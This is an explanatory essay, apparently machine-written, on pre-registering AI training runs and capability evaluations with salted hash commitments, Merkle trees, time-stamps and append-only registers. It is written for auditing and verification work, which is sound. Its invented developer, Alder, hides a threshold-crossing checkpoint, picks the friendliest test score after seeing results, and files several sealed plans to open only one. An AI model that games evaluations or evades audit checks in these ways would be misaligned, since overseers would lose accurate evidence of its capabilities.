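# Committing to AI training plans and evaluation protocols before a run starts

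## What developers would commit to before a run, and why the timing matters

Advance commitment to training plans is a proposal for making claims about AI development easier to check. Before training a new model, a company would write down its training plan, which intermediate versions it will save, and which tests it will run on them. It would then publish a short digital fingerprint of each document, called a hash commitment, and could keep the documents themselves secret. After the run, an auditor or regulator could ask to see the documents, use the fingerprints to confirm that they haven't been changed, and compare them with the company's records of the run.

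### How developers train and test a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, software adjusts the weights in one continuous series of steps, from a starting state to a final model. In each step, it feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in the model's predictions, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described runs of thousands or millions of steps on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, lasting weeks or months. The largest runs have grown since.

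Each training step depends on the configuration, which consists of the data and their order, the training code, and the hyperparameters, settings that engineers choose, such as the size of each adjustment or the number of steps. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state (the running figures that the adjustment rule needs to resume). Checkpoints let a team recover from a crash and test the model partway through training. Each one is also a working model that someone could use or steal.

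Outsiders cannot recover this history from the finished weights. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that the same code and data can give different weights on a second run, so an auditor who has both still cannot confirm by repeating the run that they produced this model. The auditor has to rely on the developer's records. Aguirre and Millet expect competitive pressure to tempt developers to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes it took to get a working product.

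A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example by counting how many of fifty hacking exercises it solves. The count depends on elicitation, the effort put into bringing out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools or extra training. According to AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each promise to test for dangerous capabilities during development and, if any are found, to put safeguards in place before deploying the model. The policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set conditions for halting development. A score that crosses a threshold can therefore cost a company money and delay it by months, which gives the company a reason to care which score goes on record.

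### What a tamper-evident log leaves open

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect changes to past records. In a simple version, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. If the keeper rebuilds the whole chain, an outsider who holds a recent fingerprint can still detect the change. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach wrote that the keeper of such a log must be able to prove that logged events are still there and that the current log agrees with what others saw earlier.

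Both proofs apply only to logged events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why better cryptography does not close this gap. In a teaching example, a firm's agent sends emails and keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log verifies and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, a separate system, shows four from the same account. The agent's log would be identical whether a person approved every email or the agent also sent an unapproved one without logging it. Any rule that reads only that log must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot soundly confirm or deny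 that a person approved every email. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the software's control flagged all 28.

A developer writes its own training log, just as an agent that sends email may log its own messages. An email gateway can keep a separate count of those messages, but by default there is no independent record of a training run.

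A log also does not establish when the developer chose a test. An entry that reads "18 of 50 exercises solved" can be true, correctly dated and unaltered even if the developer looked at four results and entered only that one.

### An invented run, with and without the commitments

The proposal targets selective logging and after-the-fact test choice. Selective logging means recording favourable runs, checkpoints or test results and leaving others out. After-the-fact test choice means seeing the results before deciding which tests, settings or analyses to report.

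Suppose a developer called Alder trains a model for 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 10,000. Its safety framework promises tighter security around the weights as soon as any version of the model solves 20 of 50 hacking exercises. The checkpoint at step 80,000 solves 23. The last stretch of training teaches the model to refuse more requests, and the final model solves 18. Alder leaves the step-80,000 checkpoint out of its log and keeps it on its servers without the tighter security. The log still passes verification because nobody has altered an entry. A careful reader may notice the gap between steps 70,000 and 90,000, but a lost file or a decision to save less often would leave the same gap.

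Then Alder writes up the final model. Its team has tried the exercises four ways, with and without software tools, and with one attempt or ten at each exercise:

| Exercises solved, of 50 | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 11 | 16 |
| With tools | 18 | 24 |

Only one of the four results crosses the threshold. Alder reports the 18 and adds a paragraph arguing that a single attempt reflects realistic use. The argument may be right, but Alder thought of it after seeing the 24, and no one could learn that from the log.

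Under the proposal, Alder would have filed a run plan, including a checkpoint schedule, and an evaluation plan with a register, an append-only list kept by someone other than the developer. The run plan would state the configuration, the data and the compute budget (how much computing the run may use), and its schedule would list the ten checkpoints by step number. The evaluation plan would name the exercises, the tools and number of attempts, the checkpoints to be tested, and the score that counts as crossing the threshold. The missing eighth checkpoint would then be a departure from a dated commitment, and Alder would have to account for it. If the evaluation plan specified tools and ten attempts, Alder could not report the 18 in place of the 24 without the substitution showing.

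Alder wrote both the schedule and the log, so the schedule is no more independent as evidence. The schedule is useful because it was written before the run, when Alder did not know that step 80,000 would be the awkward one and so had no reason to leave it off the list. It partly serves the same purpose as the second writer in Zhao's example, who supplied the missing count.

A schedule solves only part of the problem, because it covers only what Alder planned and filed. It would not list an unplanned extra test at step 85,000 or a second run that Alder never filed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which grades outside audits by the assurance they give, includes undisclosed training runs among the things auditors could still miss at a level where they have reproduced the company's own capability evaluations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly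 divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check that the large-scale computing a party has declared is what the party claims, both in how it trained its models and in how they scored on tests. The second is to check that the party has declared all of it. Advance plans help with the first task but do little for the second. They also don't fix a weak test. If Alder commits beforehand to testing its model with one attempt and no tools, the model will pass, and outsiders will at most have proof that Alder chose the easy test in advance.

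The developer must write the run plan and its schedule before the first training step, and the evaluation plan before the first result. That result comes later, but only slightly later if the developer tests checkpoints during the run.

Real evaluations leave at least as much room for choice as Alder's. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 scored tests of six leading models on four safety benchmarks. In a smaller follow-up, switching the same items between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most of the benchmarks. Scoring answers with a keyword rule instead of the model judge the study used would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. These benchmarks cover traits such as bias and truthfulness, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to tests of dangerous skills. Still,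 Alder's score of 18 out of 50 is only four percentage points below its threshold, so even a five-point increase would cross it.

The problem is worse when experiments are cheap. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that because these experiments cost so little to repeat, researchers can try many set-ups without leaving any trace in the final paper. Its proposals include disclosing how many versions of a prompt the researchers tried and which models they used during development.

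### Where the idea comes from, and how far it has got

The training half of the proposal grew out of work on proving how a developer trained a model. In the scheme of *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), the developer stores the details of its training procedure in a tree of hashes and signs the top one, so that a verifier can later check all or part of the procedure. Shavit's scheme was meant for governments. Chips would save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the developer would keep a "training transcript" of hyperparameters, data and intermediate checkpoints. For each snapshot found, the developer would have to produce a hashed transcript of a run that would have led to it. The snapshots thus provide a second record, separate from the developer's own. But the transcript describes a run that has already happened, and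 doesn't show what the developer had planned to do.

*OVIG* (2026) describes a protocol for paying a contractor to train a model. Before training starts, the model's owner publishes a specification consisting of the starting model, the dataset and the training policy. The contractor trains the model and then commits to its record of the run, and a committee re-runs randomly chosen stretches to check them against the specification. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, is usually both owner and contractor, and is not obliged to give anyone a specification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a lighter form of advance notice, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check the notice before granting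 access.

The idea of committing to an evaluation protocol in advance comes from medicine and other sciences, where researchers register a study's methods before they collect data. Gringras calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", though several papers from 2026 recommend it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators who attack a model to find its weaknesses register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist question on whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before the test was built.

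A few research projects already work this way. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) has perhaps the cleanest timing. Its researchers piloted their protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on 25 March 2026 with rules for which future models would count, and then applied it to six models released afterwards, so nobody could have seen those results before registration. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a single-author study, is closer to the full proposal. Its author archived a manifest of expected file fingerprints, test-set sizes and random seeds before training started, and later had to document a correction made after evaluation and a departure from the study's own embargo on early testing.

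In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), the researchers even sealed the sentence that would report each possible outcome. They also reclassified one official round of ten sessions as development work, but they did so in a dated amendment before the final test and listed the round in an appendix. Without the amendment and the listing, reclassifying the round would have been selective logging.

A limited search found no frontier developer that publishes fingerprints of its run plans or evaluation plans before a run starts, though one may do so unnoticed. Anthropic has used the technique for another purpose. In April 2026 it published fingerprints of unreleased reports on software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, and promised to release the reports later. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, more than 99% of those flaws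 were still unpatched at the time. The fingerprints let Anthropic prove later what it already knew in April, whereas a fingerprint of a run plan would record a plan that the company had yet to carry out.

OpenAI has come closer on timing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, it says, this documentation would amount to safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats this as a goal it has not yet reached. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), also from OpenAI, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group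 may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

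## How a hash commitment fixes a plan in time

Outsiders must be able to check a filed plan later, and competitors must learn nothing from it until then. A hash function and a random number are enough to meet both requirements. It is harder to prove when the developer filed the plan, or that it filed only one, and both proofs depend on someone else.

### From a hash to a commitment

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice approved by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. According to NIST, any change to a file will very probably give a different hash. If Alder, the invented developer, altered one digit of its compute budget, about half the bits of the hash would change.

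NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three things that should be infeasible: working back from a hash to a file that produces it, finding a second file that matches the hash of a given one, and finding any two different files with the same hash. The last requirement, called collision resistance, matters most for holding Alder to its plan, because Alder writes it. Before filing, Alder could draft a strict plan and a lax one, vary the spacing and wording of each, and search for a pair that share a hash. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against such a search, which means it would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine making 10²¹ attempts a second would need about ten billion years. The older SHA-1 offers less than 80 bits, and NIST deprecated it in 2011.

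To commit to a plan m, Alder picks a long random number r, the salt, joins it to the end of the plan and hashes the result:

c = H(m ‖ r)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Alder publishes c and keeps m and r. To open the commitment, Alder gives m and r to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result is c.

Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, compare a commitment to a message in a locked box. The sender hands over the box now and the key later. They mention that a firm bidding for a contract can commit to its bid this way without the risk that rivals hear of it. An AI company can commit to a secret training recipe in much the same way.

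A commitment is binding if its author cannot open it to a second text. To open c to a second plan, Alder would need a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash, unless the salt may be of any length. In that case, the joined text doesn't show where the plan ends and the salt begins. If Alder's plan ends with "test with tools, ten attempts", Alder could later present a plan that ends with "test with tools" and a salt that begins with ", ten attempts", and the joined text and its hash would be the same. A fixed salt length, say 64 characters for everyone, prevents this. The auditor also needs the exact file, since one extra space would make an honest opening fail.

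A commitment is hiding if c reveals nothing about m, and the salt provides this property. Suppose a competitor can guess all of Alder's plan except the compute budget, the size of the weight adjustments and the checkpoint schedule, and it sees ten plausible values for each. That makes 1,000 possible versions of the plan. If Alder had published H(m) without a salt, the competitor could hash all 1,000 in a few seconds and see which one matched. With a random 256-bit salt, it would have to try each version with up to 2²⁵⁶ salts, so it couldn't confirm even a correct guess. A long free-form document might be safe without a salt, but a standard form with a few numbers in it is not, and auditors can check standard forms more easily.

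In theory, the salted hash H(m ‖ r) might still give away part of the plan. Halevi and Micali point out that a function can resist collisions and still leak some bits of its input. In their scheme, the sender hashes the plan to a short string s, picks a long random string x and a random mixing function that turns x into s, and publishes the mixing function and the hash of x. Because x is much longer than its hash, the hash leaves most of x undetermined, so even a reader with unlimited computing power learns almost nothing about s. In practice, engineers generally assume that SHA-256 does not leak in this way and use H(m ‖ r).

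### Opening one part of a plan

An auditor who wants to check Alder's checkpoint schedule has no need to see its data. A Merkle tree lets Alder reveal one without the other. Alder first hashes each field of the plan with its own salt:

| Field of the run plan | Hash |
|---|---|
| Configuration | A = H(configuration ‖ r₁) |
| Data | B = H(data ‖ r₂) |
| Compute budget | C = H(compute budget ‖ r₃) |
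| Checkpoint schedule | D = H(checkpoint schedule ‖ r₄) |

It then hashes these in pairs, P = H(A ‖ B) and Q = H(C ‖ D), and hashes P and Q together to get the Merkle root, H(P ‖ Q). Alder publishes only the root.

To open the schedule, Alder gives the auditor the schedule, its salt r₄, and the hashes C and P. The auditor computes D from the schedule and salt, then Q from C and D, then the root from P and Q. If the result matches the published root, this schedule was in the plan. The auditor receives only hashes of the other fields, which hide their contents. Each field needs its own salt. The compute budget may be a single number, and if Alder hashed it without the secret salt r₃, an auditor could find it from C by trying possible values. Using one salt for every field would create the same problem, because opening the schedule would reveal that salt.

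The form of the tree must also be fixed in advance. If Alder could choose the number of fields and label them itself, it could include two compute budgets and later open whichever one suited it. If the tree has exactly four places and the budget always goes in the third, it can hold only one budget.

With this method, the owner of one document among N needs to keep only about log₂ N extra hashes, as Bayer, Haber and Stornetta showed in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992). For a million documents, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang apply the method to training in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Before a run, the developer would publish one hash over three parts: a hash of the private specification of the model and training step, a Merkle root of the dataset, and a Merkle root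 of the starting weights. It could then prove that one batch of text belonged to the dataset without revealing the rest. The commitment formula contains no salt. Random starting weights would make the combined hash hard to guess, but the protocol overview shows a separate public hash for each part, so a competitor with a short list of likely specifications could test each one against the specification's hash.

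### Proving the date

A hash does not record when it was made. Bayer and colleagues explain that to show a document existed before a given moment, its owner has to cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe, such as publishing its hash. Evidence that something happened after a given moment has to include something nobody could have predicted before then, like the newspaper in a photograph of a hostage.

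To show that it filed a plan in advance, Alder needs evidence that the plan existed before some moment and that the run began after it. Alder could show that the run began later by deriving the random starting weights from the receipt for its filing. If nobody could have predicted the receipt, a run that begins from those weights began after the filing. Alder might still have made an earlier trial run from other starting weights.

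The simplest way to date the filing is to ask a trusted service. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) first describes a service that keeps a copy of every document, which would be slow, expensive and bad for privacy. It is better to send only the hash. The service adds the date and time, signs the result with a secret key, and returns it. Anyone can check the signature later, and the service doesn't need to store anything. But the reader has to trust the service to keep an accurate clock, protect its key, and not sign false dates as a favor.

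To reduce that trust, Haber and Stornetta chain the certificates together and tell each client who made the next request. The service can't date a certificate ahead, because it would need hashes from requests that haven't arrived yet. It can't insert one into the past, because other people already hold the later certificates. A suspicious reader can ask the next client for its certificate, then the client after that. The service could deceive that reader only by forging a chain too long for anyone to follow. The scheme needs some clients to keep their certificates, and it dates a document only to the interval between the requests before and after it. Frontier developers start few very large runs, so a chain of only their plans might have gaps of weeks. The gaps would be minutes or less if the chain also included busier traffic.

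Publishing a hash requires less trust in any single party. Bayer and colleagues suggested combining a day's hashes into a tree and printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries would then keep on microfilm. The reader has to trust only that some copies survive unaltered. The newspaper dates a hash only to the day, so Alder would have to wait for the paper to appear before starting its run. A hash on Alder's own website is weaker evidence unless others saved copies, because Alder can edit the page. In their later *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta similarly say that their scheme depends on the hash functions and on the reliable availability of certain hash values. A public archive is a convenient substitute for the newspaper. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* reports depositing the protocol, code inventory and decision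 rules, with snapshots in the archive Software Heritage, before generating the study's random seeds.

Append-only transparency logs are the closest model for a register. The best known covers web certificates, the files that browsers use to check a website's identity. After some issuers gave out false certificates, browser makers began to require that new certificates appear in public logs. A log's operator adds entries to a growing Merkle tree and regularly signs and publishes the root. The operator can use a short list of hashes to prove that an entry is in the tree, or that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. These are the two proofs that Crosby and Wallach wanted from a log's operator. They mean the reader no longer has to trust the operator to preserve old entries. But a dishonest operator could show one tree to a regulator and another to the public, and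 each tree would pass both checks. The fraud would be detected only if someone compared the regulator's root with the public one, so the reader still has to trust that someone makes that comparison.

All of these methods fail if someone breaks the hash function, and a company may want to keep a plan sealed for years. The 1991 paper gave Ronald Rivest's function MD4 as a practical example that seemed reasonably secure, and cryptographers have since broken it. Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing old time-stamps with a newer method. To do this safely, the owner has to stamp the document and its old certificate together, before anyone breaks the old function. Haber and Stornetta would have stamped only the certificate, an error that Bayer and colleagues corrected. It could have let a forger who can produce collisions later attach a different document to the renewed certificate. Only the developer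 can renew the time-stamp of a sealed plan this way, because nobody else has the text.

### Eight plans and one opening

People can read the entries in a log of web certificates, so a site owner who finds a certificate she never requested knows that something is wrong. The entries in a log of sealed plans are random-looking strings, so a developer could seal several different plans and later reveal only the one that suits the results.

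Alder could test with tools or without, allow one attempt or ten, and test all ten checkpoints or only the final model, which makes eight possible evaluation plans. It doesn't know how its tests will turn out, so it writes all eight plans, salts and hashes each one, and files the eight commitments on the same day. After the run, it opens the commitment to the plan that allows tools and one attempt and tests only the final model. Under this plan, Alder reports a single result, the final model's score of 18 out of 50, which is below the threshold of 20. The auditor recomputes the hash, finds that it matches, and sees that the commitment is dated before the run. Nothing in the opened commitment shows that the other seven exist.

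Alder could cover many more choices with little extra work. Twenty yes-or-no choices give about a million plans, which an ordinary computer could hash within an hour. Alder could put all the plans under one Merkle root, file only that root, and later open a single plan. A careful auditor would notice, because the opening would come with twenty hashes instead of the two that a four-field plan needs.

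To prevent the trick, a register has to number every filing, so that outsiders can see there were eight. Haber and Stornetta describe the paper equivalent, a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, none left blank. With numbers alone, Alder could still claim that the eight plans belonged to eight different projects. So each filing must also name one run in readable text beside the hash, and the sealed plan must contain the same name. The register can then accept one original plan per run and treat anything later as an amendment.

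Alder could get round this by inventing eight run names, but it would then have to report eight outcomes to the register and explain seven runs that never started. It could also decline to open the other seven filings, or say it had lost the salts. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, an owner who can't produce the document loses the time-stamp. That is enough when the owner wants to prove something, such as the date of an invention, but Alder wants to keep the other seven plans hidden, so losing their time-stamps does it no harm. The rules must therefore require it to open every filing by a set date, and count an unopened one as a broken commitment. Alder could open the plans to an auditor in confidence, while the public sees only how many it filed and what became of each.

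*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype with a ledger that does part of this. A researcher posts a full "blueprint" of a training run before training starts, and a second researcher checks the result. The ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict, including the rejected ones, so a researcher who posted eight would have all eight on record. Because the researcher posts each specification in full, they also can't reveal one and hide the rest. The public specification in *OVIG* has the same advantage. A developer that keeps its plans secret loses it, and the duty to open every filing has to make up for the loss.

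The SciCheck ledger deliberately does not record the set-ups researchers try before posting a blueprint, and they can try as many as they like. Nguyen and colleagues allow this because a researcher rarely knows the final architecture or settings before training something. An earlier deadline would force the researcher to commit to a design that might not work or file one too vague to guarantee anything. The team's experiments used models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), for which a complete rehearsal takes little compute. A frontier developer can hardly rehearse its largest run in full, but it can try out its evaluation settings on an older model without recording the trials, then file the plan that gave the most comfortable score.

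### What an opened commitment proves

When the hash matches and the date is reliable, the auditor knows that this exact text existed by that date. Haber and Stornetta write that, in general, a time-stamp is evidence only that nobody back-dated the document. Alder may have written its plan a year before filing it, which would do no harm.

The proof covers only the text of the plan. If the plan refers to "our standard hacking exercises", Alder can replace the exercises later and the plan will still open correctly. To commit to the exercises as well, the plan has to contain a hash of their files. The commitment that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose similarly contains a root for the dataset.

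An opened commitment is also not evidence that anyone followed the plan. The study in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* broke its embargo on early testing, which readers know because the author disclosed it. The archived protocol would look the same if the study had kept to the embargo. Checking a run against its plan requires records of the run itself, such as the signed chain of training steps that *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes.

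*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of such records, a training platform that hashes and signs the data, configuration and finished model of every job it runs. Like Shavit's transcripts, these records don't show what the developer had planned. The platform also accepts only a few approved types of training job, so a frontier developer couldn't use it as it stands.

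A valid commitment also doesn't mean that the plan was good. Alder could commit to "save checkpoints as needed and run appropriate tests". The hash would match and the date would be valid, but the plan is so vague that nothing in Alder's later records could contradict it.

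## What a training plan must list to expose missing records

A training plan exposes missing records only if it lists the records that should exist, so that an auditor can check for each one.

### Thirty expected records

Suppose Alder's next model will take 16 × 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. The run plan schedules a checkpoint when the running total reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10²⁵. The evaluation plan names six test suites for every checkpoint, so the five checkpoints should produce 30 records.

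After the run, Alder gives an auditor a log of 27 test results. The signatures are valid, the hash chain is intact, and the log includes results from all five checkpoints and all six suites. Without the plan, the auditor has no reason to think anything is missing. With it, the auditor can draw a grid and fill it in (the columns give the checkpoint, in units of 10²⁵ operations):

| Test suite | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
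|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | yes | yes | yes | **missing** | yes |
| Biology | yes | yes | yes | **missing** | yes |
| Chemistry | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Persuasion | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI research | yes | yes | yes | **missing** | yes |
| Acting without supervision | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The hash chain could not have revealed these gaps. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, points out that removing entries from the end of a valid chain leaves a valid chain. A log that somebody cut short therefore looks the same as one that was always short. The system's verifier can tell them apart by using an entry count kept elsewhere.

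The grid gives each expected record its own place, so Alder cannot fill a gap with a repeated test. If the plan promised only "30 results", Alder could repeat the persuasion tests three times and hand the auditor 30 entries.

Whether the gaps disprove a claim depends on the claim. Zhao sorts claims about AI agents into supported, contradicted and undecidable, and the audit identifies the missing record for each undecidable claim. The gaps in Alder's records contradict its claim that it recorded every scheduled test. Its claim that no checkpoint crossed the hacking threshold is undecidable because the result needed to check it is missing.

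If the missing score was bad, Alder would rather leave the claim undecided than be found to have crossed the threshold, so the rules have to remove the advantage of not supplying it. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' protocol, an auditor asks for randomly chosen parts of a run's record. If the developer can't produce one, the auditor rejects the run and doesn't pick another part. A safety rule could likewise treat a checkpoint with a missing test as having crossed the threshold until Alder supplies the result.

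Some missing records have innocent causes, such as a failed disk. If three of the 30 records had vanished at random, all three would come from the same checkpoint only about one time in forty. But one failed disk might hold several results from one checkpoint, so the pattern alone proves little. The three surviving results at 8 × 10²⁵ are more useful because they show that the checkpoint existed and that Alder could test it. If Alder still has the checkpoint, it can run the missing tests now.

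The plan should therefore require Alder to keep every scheduled checkpoint until the audit ends. This wouldn't take much storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes, so five copies would take about four terabytes. Even with the optimizer's state, the total would be well below the 81 terabytes they consider modest for a frontier developer.

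The plan should also say who writes each record. If an outside tester runs the hacking suite and keeps its own results, Alder can't drop a result without the tester noticing. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests that companies state before training which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, for how many weeks, and with what resources. Others can then check whether the company did what it announced.

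### The fields of a run plan

A complete grid means little if the results in it come from a different run. The other fields of the plan tie the records to the run that Alder described. Its filing might look like this:

| Field | What Alder files | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, sizes, number formats | Exact, sealed |
| Data | Merkle root of the dataset, and a recipe for data made during the run | Exact, sealed |
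| Starting weights | Rule for generating them | Exact, sealed |
| Code | Hash of the training code and its libraries | Exact, sealed |
| Random seeds | Rule for deriving them from the filing receipt | Exact, public |
| Compute budget | At most 16 × 10²⁵ operations | Public ceiling |
| Checkpoint schedule | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10²⁵, and every change of training method | Exact, public |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the ceiling, or earlier on stated conditions, and test the last checkpoint either way | Exact, public |

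For the technical fields, Alder could use the three-part hash that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose:

h = H(H(arch_spec) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w₀))

Here arch_spec is a private, machine-readable description of one complete training step, and w₀ stands for the starting weights.

The description covers the model's layers and their sizes, the rule for adjusting the weights, how data is loaded, and how the software splits the work across chips. The format also fixes the order of additions, the type of chip and the versions of key software, because computers round after each addition and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Without these details, an auditor who repeated a step might get a slightly different answer and have trouble telling rounding from tampering.

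Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that their format needs no separate hash of the code, because their proof checker would reject any operation the description doesn't declare. But they estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, and they list the tool for translating ordinary training code into arch_spec as an open problem. Until both exist, a plan needs a hash of the code.

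The dataset's Merkle root fixes the text but not which batch the model sees at each step, so arch_spec also includes a seed, a number from which software generates its random choices. The same seed always gives the same choices, so an auditor who has it can work out which texts belonged to any step.

Reinforcement learning needs a different entry because the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so nobody can hash that data beforehand. Alder's plan can instead specify the seeds for sampling the model's answers, the rule for scoring them and, if another model does the scoring, that model's own commitment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list these as requirements for a future extension of their design, which so far covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text.

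The hash of w₀ identifies the weights that a run started from, but it doesn't show where they came from. Alder could secretly use 10 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, declare the result as its starting weights, and file a budget of 16 × 10²⁵ operations for a model that took 26 × 10²⁵. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their base design does not yet establish the origin of the weights. Alder's plan addresses this with a rule that lets the auditor generate the same starting weights.

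Taking the seed for that rule from the filing receipt can also prove that the run began after the filing, but it requires Alder to file twice. Alder files the plan, uses the receipt to generate the weights, and then files the weights' Merkle root before the first training step. When a run continues from an existing model, the plan should name the filing for the run that produced that model, and the total should include the operations from both runs.

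If Alder could choose its seed freely, it could also log runs selectively. Nguyen and colleagues, who designed SciCheck, point out that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different, equally valid weights. The two models may score differently on a test. Alder could train with five seeds and log only the run whose scores it liked best. That would be very expensive for a whole frontier run but much cheaper for a short final phase. If the seed comes from the receipt, Alder has to make a new filing for each new try.

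Because arch_spec describes a single step, the plan also needs entries for the whole run. One is the compute budget, which is useful partly because an auditor can check it against other facts. Belfield suggests that companies also share the expected training dates, the size of the computing cluster, a description of the data and the expected capability. These should be roughly in proportion, since researchers have found fairly regular relationships between a model's training compute, data and performance.

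The comparison is rough, however. Suppose Alder trains on 100,000 chips that can each do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach about 15 to 35% of their maximum in pre-training. At those rates, 16 × 10²⁵ operations take between 53 and 123 days. If Alder's plan gave 300 days, the auditor would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing. If it gave 120 days for a run that needed only 60, the plan would still look consistent, and Alder could use the chips for something else during the other 60.

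The checkpoint schedule determines how long training can go on without a test. Alder's checkpoints come each time the operation count doubles, so half of all its operations fall between the fourth checkpoint and the fifth. A short phase of reinforcement learning or refusal training at the end might use few operations and still change the test results a great deal. A schedule based only on operation counts would miss that phase, so Alder's schedule adds a checkpoint at every change of training method.

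The stopping rule determines which records are due. Without one, Alder could see a worrying hacking score at 8 × 10²⁵, train a little longer, and stop before the last planned checkpoint. It would then have a complete log of 24 results and a finished model that nobody had tested. Requiring tests on the final checkpoint, wherever training ends, would prevent this. The rule should also name the conditions for stopping early, such as a training error that keeps rising for a stated number of steps. Otherwise Alder could stop as soon as a score came out just below a threshold.

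### Exact values and ceilings

An exact plan makes every departure visible, including harmless ones. If Alder commits to a particular batch size and its engineers find that a smaller one works better, they have to break the plan or train a worse model. A ceiling leaves them room. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine the two by adding a fourth part to the commitment:

h = H(H(arch_spec) ‖ MerkleRoot(w₀) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ H(ex_ante_claims))

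The new part contains claims with public limits. The proposed examples are max_total_flops, a limit on the total number of operations; max_steps, a limit on training steps; training_regime, which could state that the run includes no reinforcement learning; and data_filter_hash, a reference to a data filter. With such a filter, a developer could promise that a public classifier will flag no more than a certain share of its data. Each proof about a training step would include a running total and check it against the limit, while the exact description stays private.

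The two formulas put the starting weights and the dataset in different orders, so their hashes would differ even without the fourth part. A published standard would have to choose one order.

Public ceilings still reveal something to competitors. Belfield notes that companies may regard expected computing use as commercially sensitive because it hints at a model's performance and cost. Rounding a ceiling up reveals less, but a generous ceiling constrains the developer less. If Alder files 40 × 10²⁵ for a run that needs 16, it can more than double its training without exceeding its ceiling. A register could discourage this by showing how far each finished run fell below its ceiling.

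A ceiling also makes the number of expected records uncertain. Suppose Alder's log contains all six results at each of 1, 2 and 4 × 10²⁵ and nothing later. These 18 results are the full set if training stopped at exactly 4 × 10²⁵, but 12 are missing if the run went on to 16 × 10²⁵. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the run's true total, so Alder's figure for the total needs separate evidence, such as the cluster's usage records.

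The plan should give an exact value for any field where Alder could gain by deciding late, and a bound for the rest. A range is enough for batch size, which has little to do with whether the model passes its safety tests. But if the plan required only that operations no more than double between tests, Alder could test privately at 7 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ operations and enter whichever result it preferred. The checkpoints, the tests and the stopping rule should therefore be exact.

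### Exploration before the blueprint

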